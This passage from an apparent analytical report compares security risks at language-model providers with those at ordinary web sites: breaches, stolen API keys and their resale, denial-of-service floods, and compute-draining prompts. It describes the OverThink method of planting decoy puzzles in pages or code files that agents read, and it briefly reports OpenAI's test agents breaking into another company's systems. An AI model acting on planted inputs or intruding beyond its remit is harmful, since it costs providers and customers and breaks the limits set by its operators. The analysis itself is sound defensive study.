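The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Cathedral says that it worked within Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers and looked at as little data as possible. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing and overstated what the findings meant for national security. Anthropic also says that it detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws.

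Cathedral and Anthropic each have an interest in their own version of events. Cathedral sells security services, has contracts with at least three federal agencies and, as Tangermann reports, is already valued at $1.4 billion. Anthropic has customers to reassure. But they agree that the route in was business software with unrepaired flaws, which is as much a problem for a supermarket as for a model company. Judging by what is public, this risk is the same for a language-model service as for any large web site.

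### The breaches that stay private

All these cases became public because a company admitted a breach or a researcher described one. In early 2023, an intruder entered an online forum that OpenAI employees used for confidential discussions and took details about the design of the company's AI technologies. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 but not the public, because the thief had taken no information about customers or partners. The public learned of it in July 2024, when anonymous sources spoke to the New York Times.

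Nothing in that story is specific to AI companies either. But breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that loses design secrets can often keep quiet. Thefts of technical knowledge are therefore probably underrepresented in the public cases, compared with leaks of customer records. If intruders used a special method to steal research from model companies, these reports might contain little trace of it.

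Security researchers' role also skews the evidence. The researchers who found the DeepSeek, Meta AI, Hacktron and Cathedral flaws all stood to gain from finding them at a well-known company, and similar flaws at an obscure retailer would have attracted less attention. Researchers also usually stop once they have shown that a flaw can be exploited, so their reports reveal what an attacker could reach more clearly than what a criminal would do with that access. A handful of such cases can establish that familiar failures happen at model providers, but not how often, or whether they are more common there than elsewhere.

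### Do cheaper attacks threaten every site?

Hacktron and Cathedral both used AI for work that had previously taken scarce specialists a long time. Claude inspected an old image library for missing fixes, and Cathedral's agents looked for routes through business applications. Le Monde Informatique points out that this automation still needs a flaw to exploit. But it makes searching for flaws practical in places where few people would have bothered to look.

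Hacktron's later work shows that those places are not unique to model companies. rootxharsh and colleagues found libheif in Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and several popular tools for building web sites. Chowdhary recalls that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code in 2025 to attack roughly 30 organisations.

If AI makes attacks cheaper, there is an economic reason to expect the largest increase in attacks on less valuable targets. An attack makes financial sense when the chance of success multiplied by the value of the haul exceeds the cost. If one attempt in ten succeeds and each costs $20,000, the haul must be worth more than $200,000. If AI cut the cost to $200, a haul worth more than $2,000 would be enough. Many small businesses would then become worth attacking, whereas a provider holding millions of private conversations was already worth attacking at the higher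 cost.

That calculation leaves out attackers who want secrets more than money. For them, the shortage of skilled people may have mattered more than the cost, and easier access to expertise would let more of them try to breach the best-known AI companies. An unnamed Trump administration official quoted by the Washington Post made this point about Cathedral's success, saying that if a new startup could do it, "potentially, the Chinese aren’t far behind".

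Providers have some advantages in defence, including being able to use their strongest models before anyone else can buy them. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that models now examine almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a person does, and continually look for routes that an attacker might take. He describes the effort but doesn't say how many attacks it stops. Developing such models also brings a danger that ordinary web companies don't face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI's own agents breaking into another company's systems during testing.

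AI-assisted intrusion, though, threatens a provider and a comparable large site in the same way. Outside attacks on both are becoming cheaper and more dangerous, and both need the same defences, only faster. Providers may feel much of the effect through smaller companies. Mixpanel held OpenAI's customer details, Discourse ran the forum that provided a route to OpenAI's code, and Cathedral got into Anthropic through unnamed software suppliers. Few such suppliers can match a model company's security budget, and attacks on them are getting cheaper too.

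## Stolen keys and accounts

A thief can use a model at someone else's expense by stealing an API key or login from one of the provider's customers, without breaking into the provider itself. The provider then receives what look like ordinary requests from a paying account. The trade press calls this LLMjacking, though "theft of model use" is a clearer name. Customers lose these keys and logins in much the same ways as they lose those for other sites, but a thief can do more with the ones for model services.

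### Keys in public code and on computers

The quickest way to give a program its API key is to paste the key into the code. If the programmer later publishes the code on GitHub, anyone can copy the key. Deleting the key afterwards is not enough, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of the code.

The security company GitGuardian searches new public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and other secrets. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) lists 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. DeepSeek keys accounted for 113,000 of these. Leaks of all kinds of secrets grew by 34%, to 28.65 million.

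The AI figure covers keys to chat models and to services around them, such as search tools that fetch text for the models. It may include keys that don't work, because GitGuardian counted keys with a distinctive format without checking that they were valid. For types of secret that its software often confuses with harmless text, it counted only those it judged valid. GitGuardian also added many detectors for AI services during 2025, so better detection may explain some of the growth. The company sells tools for finding leaked secrets, which gives it a reason to stress the problem.

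Providers' own products have contributed to these leaks. In 2025, 3.2% of public code changes that listed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. By December, Claude Code's rate had fallen to about the human level. People now also leave keys in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public files of this kind and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Some popular setup guides show users how to write keys directly into these files.

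Thieves can also take keys that nobody has published. Malware called Shai-Hulud 2 spread through npm packages and collected secrets from programmers' computers and servers that build software. GitGuardian examined the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets of all kinds, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret was stored in about eight places on the same machine, so an owner who deleted one copy would probably have missed others.

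### Stolen logins

Reused passwords put chat accounts at the same risk as any other accounts. A criminal who gets a list of email addresses and passwords from one breached site can try them on many others. Malware can also steal a session token, which is more useful than a password. The browser stores this string after a user logs in and sends it with each request so that the user stays logged in. Someone who copies the token can often continue the session from another computer.

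Thieves used this method against Claude subscribers in 2026. Anthropic told affected users that malware on their devices had captured their active sessions, and that the attacks did not appear to exploit a flaw in Claude (eSecurity Planet, *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage*, 2026). The attackers who took over OpenAI employees' accounts that July exploited a flaw in OpenAI's login system.

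Subscribers can find it hard to tell that someone else is using their account. OODA Loop's *Hackers are stealing Claude tokens from subscribers* describes a customer named De Swardt, who saw his usage rise from 45% to 55% of his allowance while he did no work and his scheduled tasks were paused or finished. Anthropic agreed that something was wrong but did not provide the itemised list of usage he asked for.

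Such cases show how the theft works but not how common it is. Criminals trade stolen logins privately, so outsiders cannot count them as easily as they can count keys on a public site.

### OpenCode and keys held by intermediaries

Many customers also give their keys to another company. OpenCode, a free coding agent, offers a service called Console, where teams can store their OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys. Console uses the keys to make requests for team members, who never see the keys themselves. This protects the keys from careless team members, but it also puts many teams' keys in one place.

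On the night of October 16, 2026, someone got into an old OpenCode system that the company was retiring. *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. One user lost $400 from an Anthropic account and another lost more than $1,700, according to the Chinese-language report *GPT、Claude余额一夜清空！OpenCode爆雷* (新智元, 2026). Some accounts automatically bought more credit when the balance ran out, which gave the thief more to spend.

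Some customers received usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic before OpenCode warned them (杨, 2026, *OpenCode 遭攻击*). Providers can see a sudden rise in use even when the theft happened on someone else's system.

OpenCode said the breach was related to a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model. It gave no evidence at the time, and said it could not share more while it was still responding to the breach. If it was right, the thief wanted the model's answers and did not need to sell the stolen access.

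GitGuardian found a similar danger at Smithery.ai, a company that hosts connectors. A single flaw in how Smithery built its software exposed a credential with far too much access. An attacker could have used it to reach the keys of thousands of customers across hundreds of services.

### From stolen keys to a resale market

In May 2024 the cloud-security company Sysdig described thieves who had taken cloud credentials through a flaw in Laravel, a popular toolkit for building web sites. The flaw had been publicly known since 2021. The thieves had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers.

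To test a stolen credential on Bedrock, the thieves asked Claude for an answer with a maximum length of minus one token. An error about the length meant the credential gave access to the model, while an "access denied" error would have meant it did not. The model wrote nothing, so the test should have added nothing to the victim's bill. The thieves also checked whether the victim was recording prompts.

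Sysdig found signs that the attackers were using a free program called OAI Reverse Proxy. Customers send their prompts to such a proxy, which forwards each one to a model using a stolen key from its pool. The customers never see the keys, and the operator can replace one that stops working without telling them.

Sysdig calculated how much a theft like this could cost the victim. It took a price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute and four regions in which the thief could reach that limit:

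500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day.

Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, a newer and more expensive model. Both figures are worst-case estimates, not actual bills. Over several months, Sysdig observed about 85,000 requests from attackers, 61,000 of them within three hours on July 11, 2024. If the average request cost ten cents, all 85,000 would have cost $8,500.

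Some losses are much larger. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that a theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, went unnoticed for weeks. METR often runs large tests on unreleased models and is used to odd errors and rate limits, so the warning signs did not stand out. If the theft lasted three weeks, the bill averaged almost $29,000 a day, which makes Sysdig's first estimate look plausible for a bad case.

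About 95% of the prompts Sysdig analysed involved role play. Some users of the stolen access had been banned from a model, and others lived in countries under sanctions. One user was a student at a Russian university working on a project about chatbots. By then thieves had also started switching on models that the victims had never enabled, and turning off the victims' recording of prompts.

Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in December 2024, listing ten unnamed defendants, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The group allegedly collected customers' credentials from public sources and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes creators who wrote tools for abusing AI services, providers who adapted and supplied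 them, and users who made images with them. A court order let Microsoft seize a web site the group relied on.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that members used stolen keys to make thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. It also mentions versions of the reverse proxy that Sysdig had found. Three of the alleged users do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, so the market probably also serves people who just want cheap or anonymous access. These are a plaintiff's allegations, although Microsoft could draw on its own records of how people used the stolen keys.

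*Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a more businesslike operation. Bots searched the internet for unprotected AI systems, and other machines tested them, usually two to eight hours after they appeared in public scan results. A marketplace then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price, and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, set up decoys that looked like poorly protected AI systems and recorded about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

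The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, as Cohen and Fogel acknowledge, and by late January a separate campaign looking for exposed connectors accounted for 60% of the traffic. The decoys mostly imitated models that companies run on their own machines without a password, so the sessions do not measure thefts of keys from customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. The marketplace matters more to a provider, because thieves can use it to sell whatever access they find.

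Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that one reseller, Poison Claude, accidentally revealed it had nearly 900 active users. Other resellers use free credits from accounts they opened themselves, which is fraud against the provider rather than theft from a customer.

Sysdig, Pillar and Okta all sell products that protect against these thefts, and Pillar's article ends with a pitch for its own, which is a good reason to be careful with their estimates of the problem's size. There is less reason to doubt that the market exists, since Microsoft, METR and Anthropic have all reported thefts of their own or their customers' access.

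### Comparison with stolen cloud accounts

Criminals were taking over companies' cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency long before they stole the use of language models. They start as many machines as they can and leave the owner with the bill. Cohen and Fogel compare the two kinds of theft. In both, thieves get in through leaked keys and unpatched software, and some criminals find the access themselves while others buy it.

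Stolen model access also gives the thief the victim's standing with the provider, which hardly matters to someone mining cryptocurrency on a stolen account, because anyone will buy the coins. A banned user gets an account with a clean record, and someone in a sanctioned country gets one that appears to belong to a permitted customer. An evaluator's account could be especially valuable if it can use models that are not yet on sale.

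The thief can also break the provider's rules in the victim's name. In Microsoft's case, the provider's system made the images, and its logs linked them to customers whose only mistake was losing a key. A provider that bans every account that breaks its rules will therefore punish some victims. 杨 mentions an OpenCode user whose Google project was suspended for excessive abuse after running up about €200 in charges.

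The same risks exist with other online services, where a criminal can send fraudulent messages from a stolen email account or host illegal files on a stolen cloud account. A full set of cloud credentials can also expose databases that a model key alone cannot. But people now pay for the victim's standing with a model provider, so the provider has to look for signs of theft before it treats a customer as an abuser. Sudden spikes in use and requests for models the customer has never used before are useful clues.

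### What a provider can require

**Scanning and revocation.** GitHub's Push Protection checks code for recognisable secrets before it becomes public. It relies on the known format of each company's keys, and GitGuardian cites the 113,000 DeepSeek keys as an example of what gets through before the protection covers a new provider. A provider can make its keys easier to detect by giving them a distinctive format. If a scanner finds a key in public, the provider can cancel it without the customer's permission, though this may break a working product. 新智元 reports that Anthropic cancelled all the Claude keys it suspected had leaked from OpenCode.

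Scanning only public code misses many exposed secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of companies' internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the incidents it recorded inside companies, 28% began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack.

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still did. Owners often leave a leaked key in place because they have copied it into many programs and are afraid of breaking them. A provider could end this by putting an expiry date on every key, but customers would then have to replace their keys regularly. A better arrangement is for the program to prove its identity through the system it runs on and get a short-lived credential instead of a permanent key. A stolen copy soon stops working, although a thief who still controls the machine can request a new one. A provider could require this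 of large companies more easily than of a student with a laptop.

A spending cap limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. At the rate in Sysdig's first calculation, $32 a minute, a thief would reach a $500 cap in less than 16 minutes; without a cap, the thief would spend $46,080 in a day. The provider can set a low cap by default and let customers raise it. However, when the thief reaches the cap, the victim's own programs stop working too, and attackers can cause this deliberately. Automatic credit purchases weaken the protection unless the cap also covers them. METR could not set a spending limit on its keys at the time of the theft.

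A passkey replaces the password with a secret cryptographic key that stays on the user's device or in their password manager. The site sends a fresh challenge at each login and the device signs it, so the user has no password to reuse or type into a fake page. A provider can require passkeys if it is willing to help people who lose their devices. Passkeys do not stop malware that copies a session after login. To counter that, the provider has to end suspicious sessions, and it can tie new ones to a second key that the malware cannot easily copy from the device.

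Cloud companies, banks and email services already use most of these measures. The verdicts differ mainly because of what a thief can do after getting in.

| Problem | Main remedy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Key published in code or lost by an intermediary | Cancel the key and issue a new one | Carries over unchanged |
| Reused password | Require a passkey | Carries over unchanged |
| Session copied by malware | End the session and tie new ones to the device | Carries over unchanged |
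| Stolen access used for resale or forbidden content | Cap spending, and check for theft before banning the customer | Carries over with changed terms |

### Who pays for stolen use

The provider usually bills the customer first and then decides how much to forgive. OECD's *Infostealer Malware Hijacks Anthropic Claude AI Sessions, Causing Financial Harm* (2026), a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that Anthropic cut off the intruders, removed payment methods from accounts and refunded affected users. Anthropic suspended De Swardt's account, cancelled his sessions and refunded £44.49 for the time left on his $200-a-month subscription.

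METR was not paying for its tokens, so the $600,000 of use probably took computing time from the provider rather than money from METR. When the stolen account is a subscription, the customer loses part of an allowance they have already paid for, and the provider has to run the extra requests.

Who pays for stolen use affects how hard a provider will try to prevent theft. A provider that refunds the customer has used scarce computing time for nothing, so it has a direct reason to detect theft early. If the customer pays in full, the provider earns money from the thief's requests, and its main reasons to act are the risks of losing the customer and of being blamed for what the thief produced.

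## Does the cost of each request change denial of service?

A thief with a stolen key usually wants the model's answers, but other attackers only want to stop a service from working or run up someone's bill. Junk traffic can knock a model service offline just as it can a newspaper's site, and the usual network defences work about as well for both. But a single valid request that gets past those defences can occupy a model service's expensive chips for minutes, so limiting the number of requests is a poor defence against attacks that use valid requests.

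### Ordinary floods

The best-known attack on ChatGPT came in November 2023. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is down again* lists partial outages of about two and a half hours on November 7 and a major outage the next morning that took almost two hours to fix. According to the technology site The Stack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that interest in new features was the cause. By that evening, OpenAI's status page described traffic that looked like a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, a flood from many machines at once. Service returned to normal on November 9, according to INCIBE's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack*. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and accused OpenAI of bias over the conflict in Israel.

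When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI's engineers mistook a rush of real users for an attack, The Stack recalls. The two can be hard to tell apart. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals ChatGPT Is Being DDoS-ed* described one API customer's "Too Many Requests" error as consistent with an attack, but a rate limiter returns the same error when legitimate traffic exceeds a limit.

NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) describes five waves of attack traffic against DeepSeek's chat and API addresses between January 20, 2025, the day the company released its R1 model, and January 27. Most of the traffic came from reflection attacks, in which the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the return address so that the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The waves against the API lasted 35 minutes on average, and those against the chat service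 averaged more than an hour.

On January 28 DeepSeek moved its services to a new internet address, and attackers flooded it with traffic again the same day. The security company NSFOCUS saw this as a sign of a professional team. That is weak evidence, because anyone can look up a site's current address and an attack tool can do so automatically. The attacks grew two days later. XLab, a security firm cited in Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025), saw at least two botnets (networks of hijacked machines) join in.

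Reports differ on how much the floods disrupted DeepSeek. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek faces malicious attacks after surging in popularity* (2025) says they never took the service completely offline and only made DeepSeek limit new sign-ups. NSFOCUS found the API platform still unavailable on the evening of January 28, and TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks* (2025) reports several days of disruption. DeepSeek's app topped Apple's chart of free apps that week, so demand from ordinary users probably contributed to the disruption.

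These floods were meant to fill network connections, and the language model behind those connections made no difference. The standard remedy is to put a content-delivery network in front of the service, with enough capacity to absorb the junk traffic. Cloudflare (2026), which sells this protection, says it stopped more than 8,200 DDoS attacks an hour in the third quarter of 2026, as attackers moved to shorter and more frequent strikes. A year earlier, it measured a flood of 29.7 terabits a second from Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated one to four million machines. It also reported that attack traffic against AI companies had risen by as much as 347% in a month, though a percentage like that can come from a small starting figure. An ordinary flood poses the same risk to a model service as to any large web site, and the attacks on ChatGPT and DeepSeek give no reason to think that model companies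 need a different kind of protection.

Attackers can also use a model service to flood another site with requests. In January 2025 the German security researcher Benjamin Flesch reported a flaw in the part of ChatGPT that looked up web pages for its citations. It accepted a list of links from anyone, without limiting the list's length or removing links to the same site. An attacker could send one request containing thousands of slightly different links to a victim's site, and OpenAI's page-fetching crawler would request them all at once from many IP addresses. OpenAI later disabled that entry point.

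This was an old mistake too. In 2014 a researcher showed that Facebook's Notes feature would do much the same if someone filled a note with image links that differed only in a meaningless ending. Any site that fetches links for its users needs to remove duplicates and limit how often it contacts each destination. These measures work the same way with or without a model, so this risk is also no different for a language-model service.

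### How much downtime do attacks cause?

Attacks seem to cause only a small part of the downtime at model services, though the evidence has gaps. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the outage and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had published up to August 2024. ChatGPT had 70 outages in 19 months, with about 86 hours of full or partial failure. Even if the November 2023 attack caused ten of those hours, that would be less than an eighth of the total.

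Most failures of the services in the study ended within three hours. Incidents were most common from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays than on weekends. That pattern is consistent with failures caused by heavy use and by engineers' changes to the services, although an attacker might also choose busy hours. Only 33 of the 537 incident reports that Chu and colleagues sorted by status included an explanation of the cause, so the reports can't be used to count the attacks among the rest.

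Microsoft engineers had better access to the causes of incidents. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 severe incidents on the company's own inference platform between April and June 2025. They attributed about 60% to the software that runs the models and about 20% to infrastructure such as faulty machines. The rest came from badly configured models and from operational mistakes, such as errors in alerts or traffic routing.

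Ranganathan and colleagues' scheme has no category for attacks, which suggests that attacks were not a common cause, but it could also hide some. The scheme classes exhausted resources and requests that timed out as failures of the software that runs the model. An attack using requests that need a lot of computation would produce the same symptoms, and an engineer trying to restore the service might have no reason to ask whether someone had caused them deliberately.

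Even without an attacker, ordinary software can also turn a small fault into something like a flood of requests. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in software that connects applications to several model providers, includes retry rules that amplify brief errors. Suppose a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second briefly fails. If every customer's program immediately retries three times, the service may face 4,000 requests a second just as it is recovering.

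Disruption has grown since those studies. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* covers complaints to Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services. Across four major AI apps, the number of days with more than ten times a service's usual complaints rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. User growth may explain part of the rise. Ookla, which owns Downdetector, blamed rapid expansion, failures at cloud companies and complicated agent systems, and did not list attacks among the main causes.

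On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. The companies reported a routing error, an infrastructure problem and an outage at a computing centre in Memphis, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Nobody has confirmed a common cause, though the timing might have suggested a coordinated attack. DeepSeek gave no cause for its longest outage, which lasted more than seven hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *China's AI Chatbot DeepSeek Suffers Longest Outage*.

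### What one request can use up

A flood of requests has to be large to overload an ordinary web site because sending a page takes very little computing. A content-delivery network keeps a copy of the page and sends it to everyone who requests it. A language model has to compute each new answer, and the amount of work depends partly on the answer's length.

If a server can generate 10,000 tokens a second in total, an answer of 32,000 tokens uses 3.2 seconds of that capacity, so one such request every 3.2 seconds is enough to fill the server. That is about 19 requests a minute, which one person with a laptop could send. If the answers were only 500 tokens long, filling the server would take 20 requests a second.

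If the server writes each answer at 50 tokens a second, it can work on 200 answers at once, and each of the long ones takes almost 11 minutes. All 200 have to stay in memory while the server works on them.

Memory can run out much sooner than writing capacity. For every token in the context, the model stores a key and a value at each of its layers. Meta has published the dimensions of the 70-billion-parameter version of its Llama 3 model, which has 80 layers. Each layer stores keys and values for 8 "heads", parts of the layer that look for different relations in the text. Each head uses 128 numbers, and a number usually takes up 2 bytes:

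2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes a token, or about 328 kB.

A text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, therefore takes up about 33 GB. Suppose the server has eight chips with 80 GB of memory each. The model's weights use about 140 GB of the 640 GB total, which leaves at most 500 GB for customers' conversations.

| Request on the imaginary server | Writing capacity used | Memory held by the end | Time in memory |
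|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens read, 500 written | 0.05 seconds | 0.5 GB | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 tokens read, 32,000 written | 3.2 seconds | 11 GB | Almost 11 minutes |
| 100,000 tokens read, 20,000 written | 2 seconds | 39 GB | Almost 7 minutes |

About a dozen requests like the last one would fill the memory. Together they would use only 600 of the server's 10,000 tokens a second, or 6% of its writing capacity. The server would then have to make new customers wait, or discard some caches and recompute them later, which adds work when it is already strained.

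These figures are illustrative. Other models store fewer numbers for each token, and a provider spreads requests across many machines. If many customers send the same long document, the server may share one cache among them. But an attacker can prevent this sharing by changing a few words near the beginning of each copy, because the stored keys and values for later tokens depend on everything before them.

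### Older attacks by costly request

Long before chatbots, attackers knew how to make a few requests use a lot of computing time. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach of Rice University described algorithmic complexity attacks. Many programs store records in a hash table, which uses a short calculation to decide where each record goes. The table is fast when the records spread out evenly, but an attacker can choose records that all belong in the same place, which forces the program to search through them one by one. Crosby and Wallach used this method to overwhelm a network-monitoring program with less traffic than a dial-up modem could carry.

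Search pages and databases have a similar weakness. A search for a rare product number may use an index and finish immediately, whereas a search for any text containing the letter "a" may make the database read every record. Site owners stop slow queries after a few seconds, limit the number of results and add indexes. Some also limit how much work each user's queries can require. GitHub's query service, for example, gives each user an hourly allowance of points and deducts more for a complicated query.

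Programmers could repair the hash table by adding a secret random number to the calculation, so attackers could no longer predict where records would go. The slowness was an accident that no customer wanted. With a language model, the requests that take the most computation are often the most valuable. A lawyer who submits a 100,000-token contract and asks for a detailed review is using the service as intended, and an attacker's request can look the same. Better software can reduce the computation both requests take, but it can't eliminate the attacker's long requests without also eliminating the lawyer's.

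### Experiments with costly prompts

The idea of attacking a language system by making it do more computing predates ChatGPT. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published a method for finding "sponge examples", inputs that use as much energy or time as possible. They used a genetic algorithm, which makes many variants of an input, keeps those that use the most, and varies them again. When they tried the method on a live service, Microsoft's Azure translator, response times rose from about a millisecond to about six seconds. The text didn't need to make sense, so a reader would have noticed something odd.

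Reasoning models are more exposed to this kind of attack because they write intermediate text, called reasoning tokens, before answering, and the amount varies with the problem. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker hides a time-consuming puzzle, or decoy, in a web page or file that the model will read while helping someone else, so the attacker never has to write to the model directly. The user gets a correct answer and doesn't see the extra work.

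Kumar and colleagues first looked for problems that make models think for a long time. How hard a problem is for people poorly predicted how long the models would think. Three reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku puzzle but 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They suspect that the best decoy problems have many small steps that a model can check, because the model tries again after each failed check. For most tests they used a Markov decision process, a planning problem that requires repeatedly calculating the value of moving between states.

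They then asked another language model to write variations and kept those that used the most reasoning tokens. They gave the victim model a harmless reason to solve the puzzle, such as adding the word "true" or "false" to the answer depending on the result. In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars. The model used 384 reasoning tokens with a clean article and 10,624 when the article contained the puzzle. Both times it correctly answered that nobody had landed there.

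Those 10,240 extra tokens would cost $2.76 at the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5.5 Pro, $270 per million output tokens. The table gives the paper's headline increases, but single requests such as the Mars question can exceed them.

| Test | What the model had to do | Headline increase in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | Answer factual questions using web articles | 13 times |
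| SQuAD | Answer questions about a given passage | 46 times |
| MuSR | Solve mysteries and allocation problems from a long story | 12 times |
| Images with added distracting details | Answer questions about a picture | 2.7 times |
| Coding agents | Write programs using poisoned code or instructions | 17 times |

The coding tests are closest to how people now use agents. Kumar and colleagues put decoys into 90 sets of code, introductory notes and skill files (instructions for doing a type of task), then tested them on Codex, Claude Code and the free agent OpenCode. One request for a blackjack game used 9,693 reasoning tokens instead of 215, or 45 times as many, so the 17-fold figure is evidently an average over several tasks.

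The experiments used commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and most tests used between 50 and 150 questions. Kumar and colleagues kept the numbers small to avoid burdening the services, so they showed that an outsider can make a live model do far more work, but not that anyone could bring down a provider that way. Many of the models they tested, including o1 and Claude 3.7, are now old. The paper reports that newer models use up to 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens, which would make each successful decoy more expensive.

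Other methods are harder for an attacker to use. According to Kumar and colleagues, one needs access to the model's internal calculations, which users of a commercial service don't have. Others send the target model many trial prompts, and a provider could notice the pattern. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) applies the 2021 genetic algorithm to reasoning models whose internals the attacker can't see. According to its review of earlier work, models also get stuck in repetitive reasoning when an honest question leaves out an important fact, so a detector could mistake such a question for an attack.

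Agents can multiply the costs by calling tools over and over. Kumar and colleagues describe OTORA, an attack that makes an agent call tools excessively and then adds prompts that lengthen its reasoning. The arithmetic explains the appeal. Suppose that every round adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and the software sends all of it to the model again each time. After 50 rounds, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has received

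2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens.

A provider that keeps the earlier keys and values in memory avoids most of the repeated computation. It then has to either hold a growing cache while the agent waits for its tools, or discard the cache and rebuild it later.

Kumar and colleagues note that very long answers can delay both the victim and other customers in the queue, so a provider should watch waiting times as well as token counts.

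### Who pays for the attack

If an attacker pays the normal price of, say, $10 per million output tokens, filling the imaginary server for a day takes 864 million tokens and costs the attacker $8,640. The provider receives that money and may even make a profit, as long as it has enough spare machines for its other customers.

The largest providers also have many machines. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI gave a figure of 15 billion API tokens a minute, or 250 million a second. Much of that is probably input, which takes less compute to process, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. To add 10% to that traffic with long answers, an attacker would have to request about 780 answers of 32,000 tokens every second, at a cost of $250 a second or $21.6 million a day. A smaller provider, or a single new model running on a few hundred machines, is a much more realistic target.

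If the service is free to use, a botnet with a million machines could request those 780 answers a second with each machine asking for one every 21 minutes. No sensible limit on the number of requests would catch visitors who ask so rarely. The machines would still have to get past the browser checks, and the provider could refuse to give anonymous visitors such long answers. If answers were limited to 1,000 tokens, each machine would have to ask a question every 40 seconds to create the same load, and a million visitors doing that around the clock would be much easier to notice.

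A flat monthly subscription has a similar weakness. Kumar and colleagues point out that the user pays the same whether the assistant thinks briefly or at length, so the provider pays for the extra computation. A decoy on a popular web page could therefore cost the provider money every time a subscriber's assistant read that page, even if neither the subscriber nor the page's owner knew the decoy was there.

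An attacker with stolen keys can make the keys' owners pay for the attacker's requests. An attacker can also raise the costs of a business that has built its own chatbot on the provider's model. For example, if a shop's assistant reads customer reviews before it recommends a product, someone who plants a decoy in a review makes each recommendation use more tokens, and the shop pays the provider for them.

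OWASP included denial of wallet in the 2025 version of its entry on unbounded consumption. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* lists it beside oversized inputs and prompts designed to drain computing resources. Singh and colleagues call the closest traditional threat "Economic DoS". Cloud customers faced this threat before language models, because a site that automatically rents more machines during a flood of traffic may stay online but then receive an enormous bill. An attacker can run up a similar bill on a language-model service with much less traffic.

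As with stolen keys, the provider may profit from the extra requests in the short run, but those requests use chips that other customers need. The provider can also detect the attack more easily than the customer can, because it can compare the customer's usage with that of thousands of others.

### Limits, and what they cost honest users

A limit on tokens can restrict an attacker more than a limit on requests does. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows an ordinary customer to receive 60 answers of 500 tokens, or 30,000 tokens. It also allows an attacker to request 60 answers of 32,000 tokens, or 1.92 million tokens, which would fill more than three of the imaginary servers. A limit of 100,000 tokens a minute would not affect the ordinary customer but would allow the attacker only three long answers. Providers already use limits of this kind, such as the 500,000 tokens a minute in Sysdig's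 estimate of the cost of a stolen account.

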